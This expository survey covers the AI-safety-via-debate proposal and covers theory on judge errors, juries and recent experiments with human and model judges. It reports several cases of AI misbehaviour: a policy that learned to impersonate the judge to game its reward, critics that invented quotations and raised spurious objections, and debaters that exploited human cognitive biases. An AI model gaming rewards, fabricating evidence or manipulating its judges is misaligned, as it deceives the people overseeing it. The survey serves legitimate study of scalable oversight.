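In iterated amplification, a person or a network that imitates one asks the sub-questions that would expose a mistake. In debate, a second AI system looks for the mistake, and a person only has to recognize it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game with four steps:

1. Two agents see the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
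3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.

Debate is a zero-sum game between two agents. Developers might instruct the judge to pick the agent that said the most useful true thing. One network can play both sides and train by self-play, as AlphaZero did. After training, developers can use the network's first answer and skip the debate.

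Suppose someone asks two debating agents, Alice and Bob, where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover beaches, prices and weather, but the judge follows a single line of argument and has to settle only its last point.

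Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a liar loses to a well-trained opponent, and both agents do best by telling the truth. They treat the claim as empirical. It depends on the judge, since a sound refutation doesn't help an agent if the judge rejects it.

### The judge as a function

Irving and colleagues estimate how much a judge could supervise this way by analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as sudoku. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

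The analogy replaces the judge with H, a fast program that reads a question and some statements and returns true or false. If one agent supplies evidence x for its answer to a question q, the judge can confirm the answer whenever some x makes H(q, x) true. This covers the problems in NP. With an opponent who replies y, the condition becomes

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true

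Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, debate with perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE.

For example, Alice might claim to know how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576 and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. They split that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and test whether that number is prime.

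Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that H is always right.

Human models enter debate in three places. The first is H, an explicit but very simple model with no β and no account of how a person reaches a verdict. Second, developers may train a network to predict the judge's verdicts, because human time is expensive. Irving and colleagues expect this network to need less data than the debaters do, because they assume judging is easier than debating. Third, the debaters may form an emergent model of the judge, because knowing what persuades the judge helps them win. If a person judges every debate, the judgments come directly from that person, and only the emergent model remains.

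Irving and colleagues foresaw that debate could run into trouble with belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument partly by whether one already accepts its conclusion. Skilled debaters would probably learn to influence this bias in their judges. That would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to increase, and do harm otherwise.

### A judge that is not a person

Debate doesn't need a human judge. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as a debate game in which the rules of Go decide the winner in place of a judge.

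"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The judge was a network trained to recognize a digit from four or six of its bright pixels, picked at random. Two agents saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel each. The judge saw only those pixels and chose whichever of the two digits fit them better.

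| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | With debate, if the liar can change its claim | With debate, if the liar must commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The test in the last column was hard for the honest agent, because the liar could try all nine wrong digits in separate games and won the image if any of them worked. But the honest agent chose its pixels well, so the comparison with random pixels doesn't separate the benefit of well-chosen pixels from the benefit of having an opponent.

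The agents had a perfect model of this judge and did not have to learn what would convince it, because they planned each move by simulating 10,000 continuations and scoring them with the judge itself. The lies that still succeeded were concentrated on a few digits, so even this simple judge had consistent weaknesses that an agent who knew it well could find. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, probably because the agents could reveal only bright pixels. This rule kept an honest agent from disproving an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 has a stroke.

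### What later theory asks of the judge

The PSPACE result assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limits, and in 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater could exploit them. In an obfuscated argument, one debater quickly produces a long chain of reasoning with a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a form of debate for questions whose answers a person could check by reading a complete argument, however long. One AI debater writes out the whole argument, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument. The honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to produce the argument, even against an opponent with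 unlimited computing power.

In their theory of debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any question without revealing how. When the judge consults the oracle, a real person gives a verdict, but a debater who consults it is predicting what a person would say. The debaters therefore need a good model of human judgment, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be assuming too much accuracy.

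They also allow for people who disagree. Suppose Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study because of a flaw in its method. She must state how likely a person is to agree that the study has this flaw, say 75 percent. If Bob disputes that figure, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if close to 75 percent of them agree that it has the flaw.

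The number of judgments then grows with K², where K measures how far the final conclusion can shift when every individual judgment shifts a little. If K is 1, a one-point shift in the judgments moves the conclusion by at most one point. Even then, the protocol as published requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, because it checks Alice's estimate against the raters' judgments to within a fraction of a percentage point. A tighter proof could reduce this number, but a constant number of judgments may still be impractical.

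*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also aims to use few judgments from a human oracle, but covers a broader class of questions. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Bob doesn't have to find the hidden flaw in an obfuscated argument, and the rewards are meant to make such arguments lose. The method requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities must not change the conclusion. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) note in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that the method gives no answer to unstable questions, so it is of little use if most important questions are unstable.

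In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits of a debate that the judge has to read. If one debater, Alice, writes out a computation with about a million simple steps, her opponent, Bob, needs 20 bits to name the step he disputes. The judge reads those 20 bits, Alice's result for that step and the step's two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem efficient debate can solve, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The result assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who follows a fixed rule without error. In the example, a judge who misread one of the 20 bits would check the wrong step.

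In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) count questions to the oracle instead. Suppose Alice says that a claim is sound because 66 of the 99 published papers on it support it. If most papers don't support it, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrongly counted, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding one by picking one of the 66 at random. If Alice had said 50, one wrongly counted paper would be enough to overturn her argument, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under their rules, Bob can object that such an argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

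The sensitivity, written ρ, is 4 in the example with 66 papers. If an argument has d levels, each with sensitivity ρ, Bob finds a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in each debate, so catching it reliably takes somewhat more than ρᵈ debates. Three levels of 99 sub-claims contain 970,299 final questions, but ρᵈ is 64. The method saves no work over checking every final question if every sub-claim has to be true. For example, with two sub-claims at each of ten levels, ρ is 2 and ρᵈ is 1,024, which is also the number of final questions.

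Li and colleagues then prove that no protocol can do much better if its only access to human judgment is through verdicts. Getting past this limit would require some knowledge of how people judge, and they doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment as computer scientists do with a program. They mention one alternative, from Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), that uses a single AI system with no opponent. It works if the conclusion survives errors in a small share of the oracle's answers, or if those answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. There is no obvious reason to expect human judgments to follow such a pattern.

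In all these results, the oracle's answer is the standard of truth, even if it varies between raters. They therefore show that a debate can reproduce the conclusion of extensive human judgment, but not that this conclusion would be right.

### When the judge is consistently wrong

Some errors are random, such as a tired judge's slips. Debaters can't predict these, and Buhl and colleagues expect them to average out over training. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the judge gives the same wrong answer every time a question comes up.

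The ten-level tree from iterated amplification ends in 1,024 questions. Suppose Alice's argument has this shape and is correct, and the judge is consistently wrong on 0.1 percent of questions, scattered at random. If Bob picked a final question at random, he would win unfairly about once in a thousand debates. But Bob chooses which branch to dispute at every level, so if he knows where the judge errs, he can steer the debate to a question the judge gets wrong. The chance that at least one of the 1,024 questions is like this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, so he would win about 64 percent of the time. A dishonest Alice could similarly arrange her argument so that its false step falls on a question the judge gets wrong.

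Debate needs only one final judgment where the full tree would need 1,024, so when the judge makes a rare error, that error decides the result. In the full tree, other answers may outweigh one wrong answer at the bottom.

Buhl and colleagues sketch how a company might argue that an AI system that does research for it is safe. They assume that a simulated judge replaces people in most debates, so they need to limit both how often people are systematically wrong and how often the simulation systematically departs from people. If each rate is 0.1 percent and the errors fall on different questions, the judge is wrong on 0.2 percent of questions, and Bob's chance rises from 64 to 87 percent.

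Evidence for either limit is hard to get. Developers could run trial debates in mathematics and compare the verdicts with known answers, but good judges of mathematics may do worse on questions without known answers. The simulated judge might also misrepresent people deliberately, possibly in collusion with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument. They limit their case to questions about AI research that involve no value judgments, where they think people have less systematic bias.

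To steer the judge toward errors, a debater has to learn how the judge decides. Most theory assumes the debaters already know this. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) give the debaters a set of possible judges and let them work out from the verdicts which one they face. They find that wrong verdicts can badly disrupt this learning. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, 100 false labels lead to somewhat more than 100 mistakes. In some debate problems, the number of mistakes grows with k × d, where k is the number of wrong verdicts and d is the number of mistakes the debaters would make with a perfect judge. With 100 wrong verdicts and a d of 10, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. These are worst cases built for the proof, but the debaters in them aren't trying to mislead anyone.

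Lechner and colleagues also construct a problem in which opposed debaters can be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake. They suggest that developers try training cooperative debaters. Irving and colleagues had considered and rejected rewarding both agents for honesty, because two agents with a shared reward could agree on lies that sound consistent. Lechner and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the cooperating debaters already want to find the truth, which is what debate is supposed to achieve.

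### Letting a debater overrule the judge

A 2025 proposal builds the judge's errors into the rules of debate. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. Before the argument starts, Bob, who is attacking Alice's claim, commits to a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer.

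With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can then win only if she has an argument that survives any set of errors of that size, a requirement similar to stability and low sensitivity. Suppose ε is 0.1 percent and the tree has 1,024 final questions, so Bob can overrule one answer. If Alice's argument needs every answer to be right, Bob overrules one and wins. If the two halves of the tree are separate arguments and either is enough, Alice wins, because Bob would have to overrule an answer in each half.

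Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, so the proposal uses a saved copy of Bob. The copy accepts or rejects a given question, then resets so it can't adjust its answers as the debate goes on. The developers sample questions to check that the copy doesn't reject too many. A difficulty is that Bob has to work out in advance which answers he would want to overrule anywhere in the tree.

The proposal limits the judge's errors to a fraction ε of questions but doesn't specify which questions count. Suppose they are the ten million questions that people normally face, and the judge is wrong on 0.1 percent of them, or 10,000. Trained debaters might raise questions that people rarely ask, and all 1,024 questions in a tree could come from those 10,000. The judge would then meet the 0.1 percent limit but be wrong on every question in the tree.

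The other candidate is the questions that trained debaters raise. Developers can observe these, but they would have to show that people answer 99.9 percent of them correctly, and the questions may change as training continues.

One commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known answers to compare with the judge's. The reply was that teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, and that comparing the judge's answers with theirs gives some idea of ε if the developers know which questions to sample. About 3,000 such comparisons without an error would support an error rate below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. These comparisons would still miss any error that the expert team shares with the judge.

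A second reply was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. The person who suggested this admitted that it was not a great option. It gives the largest error rate at which the method is still useful, but people's actual error rate could be higher.

The same commenter doubted that many questions have arguments of the required kind. Suppose the judge can always tell whether a computer program will eventually stop, and Alice and Bob are debating one program. The answers that bear on that program are a tiny share of all the answers the judge could give, so Bob can overrule them all. Alice then wins only if she can prove her case without the judge. This objection is strongest when ε is a fraction of everything people might be asked. If ε is instead a fraction of the questions raised in debates about that program, the relevant answers are a much larger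 share, and Bob can't overrule them all.

### Juries

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several judges might reduce belief bias. In the talk abstract *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) develops this into debate-by-jury, in which several people judge each debate. He argues that debaters can steer toward a single judge's blind spots, and that a jury helps when its members' errors are relatively uncorrelated.

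A jury can be less accurate than a single juror if the jurors share a bias. Suppose that on one question in a thousand, 60 percent of people prefer the wrong answer, and that people are reliable on the rest. Alice's honest argument again has 1,024 final questions, so it has a 64 percent chance of containing at least one that most people get wrong. If Bob steers the debate to such a question, a single juror picked at random sides with him 60 percent of the time, so he wins unfairly in about 38 percent of debates. A majority of 25 jurors sides with him 85 percent of the time, like the 25 raters in the RLHF example, which raises his unfair wins to about 54 percent of debates.

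If Bob didn't know which questions these were, he would rarely reach one, so the jury would do little harm. Choosing jurors with different backgrounds could make their errors less alike, but it would not remove a bias that most people have. Irving and colleagues also considered giving more weight to people who judge better, and Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claims people tend to get wrong. Both require developers to know something about where human judgment fails.

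## Experiments on debate with human and AI judges

Theorists can assume that a judge errs on a fixed share of questions, but only experiments can show how people and language models judge real debates. Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Researchers usually assign that answer at random, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time. In consultancy, as in ordinary RLHF, nobody points out the model's mistakes. If the opponent in a debate does point them out, judges should be more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy.

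### Early experiments with a hidden text

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier results as mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one and two turns did not make judges more accurate on hard questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues (2023) got a better result by letting the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges in the same setup, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more.

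An honest debater has an advantage when the text is hidden from the judge. A judge who hasn't read a story can only guess why its main character left home. The honest debater can quote the sentence that gives the reason, and the dishonest one has to explain the quotation away. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. Some of the gain therefore probably came from debaters finding evidence rather than from judges checking arguments better.

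In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind led by Zachary Kenton tested debate without the hidden text. Their judges were language models weaker than the debaters, and the tasks included mathematics, coding and logic. Debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described these results as a gap in the case for debate.

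Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) got a more hopeful result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Judges became 4 percentage points more accurate when models were trained to win debates, but training a consultant to persuade the judge brought no such gain. This study also used questions about long texts, so it left open whether debate helps a judge who has all the evidence but lacks the ability to evaluate it.

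### People as judges

Carro and colleagues tested human judges on subjects that most people know little about. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only explored the idea. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for each statement, in three turns of at most 100 words. Each judge read one debate and picked a statement both before and after reading it.

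The experiment had 507 participants in five conditions. Among those who judged one debate alone and answered the same question before and after, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance, but the judges became more confident.

The rise is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. If everyone had dropped their belief and guessed, the average would have risen to 50 percent, and 53 or more would have been right about one time in eleven. The final figures for debate and consultancy differ by only 9 points, which could be due to chance in groups of this size. The result is encouraging because judges who started out wrong changed their minds more often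 than those who started out right, but a larger experiment would be needed to confirm that debate beats consultancy.

Carro and colleagues also found that judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Of the judges who read a debate on their own question, 61.3 percent were right afterwards, compared with 75 percent of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Developers could train only on confident verdicts, but at that threshold they would discard almost three quarters of the data.

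Grouping the judges and weighting their votes by confidence gave the highest accuracy, 65.3 percent after the debate compared with 45.8 percent before it. Letting small groups discuss the debate before deciding did not improve accuracy. The voting result gives some support to debate by jury. However, the debaters had to defend fixed statements, so they couldn't steer toward questions that most jurors get wrong, where theory predicts that a jury does harm.

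### Manipulating the judge

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can move human judges when the evidence stays the same. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had to stick to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's later turns to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. The rewritten side used one of four techniques:

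- anchoring, which relies on people giving too much weight to what they hear early;
- logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options;
- professional-sounding jargon that adds no content;
- greater length.

The experiment used 68 debates, four original and 64 manipulated. Each of 369 participants read one and judged which suspect was guilty. On average, manipulation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If a debate would otherwise split the judges evenly, the manipulating side would win about 58.6 percent of the verdicts. Moving the technique from one debater to the other would therefore change each side's share by about 17 points.

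The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant by itself. The study supports the claim that this kind of rhetoric sways people, but it doesn't show which technique does so.

The researchers also selected the debates for persuasiveness. Six language models judged each manipulated debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6-point figure therefore doesn't describe the effect of jargon that a debater happens to use. It may be a better guide to training, which also keeps whatever moves the judge and repeats the selection many more times. The researchers selected the debates with language models but tested them on people, so the two kinds of judge may share some weaknesses.

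Judges who correctly identified the manipulated side were less likely to choose it, doing so 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. But only 30 percent identified it, and they were asked after giving their verdict. Judges who explained their choice in terms of physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Neither comparison shows cause and effect, since more careful readers may both notice tricks and judge better.

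Liu and colleagues report an even larger effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. This result is less secure than the main one because the honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. The mysteries where it spoke first may have been easier.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people correct their beliefs, and Liu and colleagues conclude that cognitive biases compromise it. The two results are compatible because Carro and colleagues compare the same people before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues compare debates with and without manipulation. No participant in Liu's experiment judged a case without a debate, so it can't show whether debate is better than no debate. If the figures carried over, a manipulative liar would cut the accuracy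 of Carro's judges after a debate from 57.6 percent to about 49 percent, which is still higher than before the debate but no better than guessing.

Carro's debater models argued for their assigned statements without being told to exploit biases, while Liu's followed detailed instructions for doing so. Debate training rewards whatever wins, so Liu's experiment comes closer to the danger theorists worry about. But it doesn't show that training would produce these techniques, because the researchers supplied them.

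### When judges already expect the AI to be right

In both experiments, judges saw two opposing cases and had no reason to trust one debater more than the other. But people who check an AI system's work often know its answer and expect it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied that situation in *Confirmation Bias*.

Recchia and colleagues began with data from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On the factual questions, people did best when they talked to the model least. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy can score higher than the person or the model alone, even if the person never checks the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 percent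 of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, and the model is right 75 percent of the time on both groups of questions. Alone, the person scores 70 percent. If they accept the model's answers to the questions they don't know, they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 85 percent. But they also accept every false answer the model gives to those questions, which are the ones where oversight matters.

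In a preliminary experiment, 192 people used a language model to answer difficult questions. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, and people who consulted it were right 69 percent of the time. A second group also read one-turn debates, with an argument for each option, and was right 73 percent of the time, which didn't differ significantly from the model alone.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers checked GPT-4's answers in law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They could research each question online, and half of them also received guiding questions from the model. The guiding questions gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with several turns, so their results are limited evidence about full debate. But they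 suggest that time and access to sources won't necessarily correct a judge who starts out trusting the system.

### Language models as judges

In most training debates, the judge will be a language model. Carro and colleagues had several models judge their debates, and the results varied across models much more than the theory's generic term "judge" suggests.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
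|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The models started well ahead of people, probably because the relevant facts appeared in their training text. A judge that already knows the answer has little to learn from a debate and can lose confidence in that answer when a stronger model argues against it. For Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy reduced accuracy by about as much as debate did.

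To imitate people who start out wrong, Carro and colleagues instructed some model judges to hold a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 hold more firmly to its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent when that belief was true and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent when it was false. With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy instead rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. These tests are hard to interpret because Carro and colleagues told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it for strong reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction.

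When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, accuracy dropped from 49 to 44 percent, mostly because panels with a correct majority switched to the wrong answer during discussion. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in panels of seven whose judges used different models and had different assigned personalities. The experiment varied both at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

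Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that predicts when a model judge will benefit from debate. In their format, a proposer answers a question, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its own answer without a critic, so it never has to argue for a claim it would reject. This makes consultancy a harder baseline to beat than when researchers assign the consultant a false answer half the time.

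The judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss, 120 billion | gpt-oss, 20 billion | 1.4 |
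| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

In the three pairings with gains, the judge approved fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. Approving fewer wrong answers helps training more than rejecting fewer right ones would, because rewarding a wrong answer trains the policy to repeat it, while failing to reward a right one only slows learning.

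In the pairings with gains, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two pairings without gains, the critic was no better than the judge, and once a critic had spoken, the judge checked the work much less often and summarized the disagreement instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

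Their online post about the results, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, is more skeptical about the judge. It attributes much of the gain to the critic's greater ability and describes the judge as "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's view, although the prompt told the judge to verify the solution for itself. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that checking is essential. If the skeptical reading is right, the critic is largely doing the judge's job. That is harmless as long as the critic reports what it believes, as it did in these experiments, where nobody trained it to win. But a critic rewarded for persuading the judge has a reason to object to correct answers too.

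### Training debaters against a model judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained such a critic at Google DeepMind. They chose mathematics problems with known answers so they could see when the judge was wrong, but did not use those answers in the debate training.

A single model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved a problem as Alice and then criticized that solution as Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gave eight verdicts on whether the solution was correct. If six of the eight favored Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The judge stayed fixed during training. The comparison policies were one trained without Bob, which is ordinary RLAIF, and one trained on a verifiable reward that checked the final answer.

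At its peak, the policy trained with ordinary RLAIF solved 72.6 percent of new problems. Debate reached 74.7 percent, and the verifiable reward 77.3 percent. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with a weak judge and training with a perfect answer checker.

Kenton and colleagues consider what happened during training more important than the two-point gain. In ordinary RLAIF, Alice's reward kept rising after her accuracy began to fall. She learned to add comments impersonating the judge to her solutions, and did so in almost every solution by the time training was 60 percent complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With Bob in the game, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak. A developer who can't measure accuracy won't know when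 to stop training, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more valuable than the two-point gain suggests.

Bob also exploited the judge's preference for long arguments. In early experiments his criticisms grew longer until he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words and a penalty for going over. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way. However, a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

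Even with limits, Bob didn't become an honest critic. The standard prompt told him to confirm correct solutions and to raise only serious flaws. Early in training he often conceded, but later he rarely did and sometimes complained about trivial ambiguities in a problem's wording. He behaved the same way under a prompt that told him to attack, because his reward depended only on the judge rejecting Alice's answer.

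The researchers also weakened the judge by making it answer in fewer than 50 words without reasoning first. Bob then invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a chance to reply brought her accuracy almost back to the level debate had reached with the stronger judge, even though she too resorted to capital letters and accusations. With the stronger judge, the extra turn had made no difference.

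In another test, Bob learned from the true answers. He quickly became good at recognizing which of Alice's solutions were correct, but he improved slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was stubborn or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. Either way, a critic that knows the truth does not automatically win, and Irving and colleagues' original proposal needs it to win.

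Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. They attribute the difference from their own result partly to the problems. Wells's team used an easier dataset, most of which their model could already solve, so they limited its reasoning to leave room for improvement, whereas Kenton's model still had a lot to learn as both solver and critic.

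A solver can improve while its judge gets worse. Suppose 70 percent of solutions are correct, and the critic's attacks lead the judge to reject 60 percent of correct solutions and 90 percent of wrong ones. The judge is then right only 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. But a correct solution still earns reward four times as often as a wrong one, so training still pushes the solver toward correct solutions. Developers who want only the solver's answers can accept an unreliable judge more easily than those who want to use debates to check work after training.

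### Cooperating instead of competing

Some researchers think debate's competitive format is itself the problem. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models that give different answers try to settle the disagreement. Each looks for the premise or step on which they differ and may then keep its answer or adopt the other's, whereas in a standard debate each has to defend its original answer to the end. A weaker judge reads the discussion and chooses an answer.

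On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1 percent of the time after this procedure and 49.2 percent after debate. Jiang and colleagues studied only questions on which the two models disagreed and one was right, so a judge picking between them at random would score about 50 percent.

The method works by leaving less to the judge. Jiang and colleagues assume that the judge almost always accepts an answer on which both models agree. Let q be the judge's chance of picking the right answer when they disagree. Then, approximately,

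accuracy in debate = q

accuracy with cooperation = P(both settle on the right answer) + q × P(they still disagree)

Suppose the models agree on the right answer 45 percent of the time, agree on the wrong one 25 percent of the time, and disagree in the remaining 30 percent. Cooperation then raises the accuracy of a judge who can only guess from 50 percent with debate to 60 percent. But it lowers the accuracy of a good judge, with q at 0.8, from 80 percent with debate to 69 percent.

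The scheme also depends heavily on the models' honesty. Jiang and colleagues assume the models broadly follow their instructions and reason reliably, and they say dishonest models would defeat both methods. Irving and colleagues had rejected a shared reward because two dishonest models could mislead the judge simply by agreeing with each other.

### Swapping the judge

A model can replace a human judge without any change to the rules of the debate, since the judge only has to name a winner, but the results can change a great deal. Debates between copies of the same Claude model made human judges more accurate but, if anything, made Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate. In Kenton's experiments, an extra turn helped the weakened judge but had no effect on the stronger one.

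The right remedy also depends on the judge. Kenton and colleagues found their word limit by watching Bob beat one particular judge on problems whose answers they knew. Another judge might favor confident wording, technical vocabulary or whoever speaks last, and a word limit would do little about these. Developers who change the judge would have to look for its weaknesses again, and on questions without known answers they may not be able to tell when a debater is exploiting one. Kenton and colleagues also point out that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training, so a person supervising a far more capable system might fail in quite different ways.

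One response is to build more realistic models of human judges. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* describes a project that aims to do this by recording whole debates, the evidence each side used and the reasons for each verdict. The researchers want developers to use these models to train and evaluate AI systems, and they plan a first version for September 2026. The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues belongs to the same line of work.

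An accurate model of human judges would reproduce their mistakes. If developers used it as the judge, debaters would earn more reward by using the rhetoric that shifted verdicts by 8.6 points, and they could practice against it millions of times. Developers could instead use the model to find such weaknesses before training and correct for them. Suppose a technique raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 58.6 percent. On the logistic scale of the Bradley–Terry formula, this is an advantage of about 0.35, and developers could subtract that amount from a debater's score whenever the debater uses the technique. They would need to detect the technique reliably, which most of Liu's participants could not do, and to distinguish long arguments that are manipulative from those that are long because a mistake takes time to explain.
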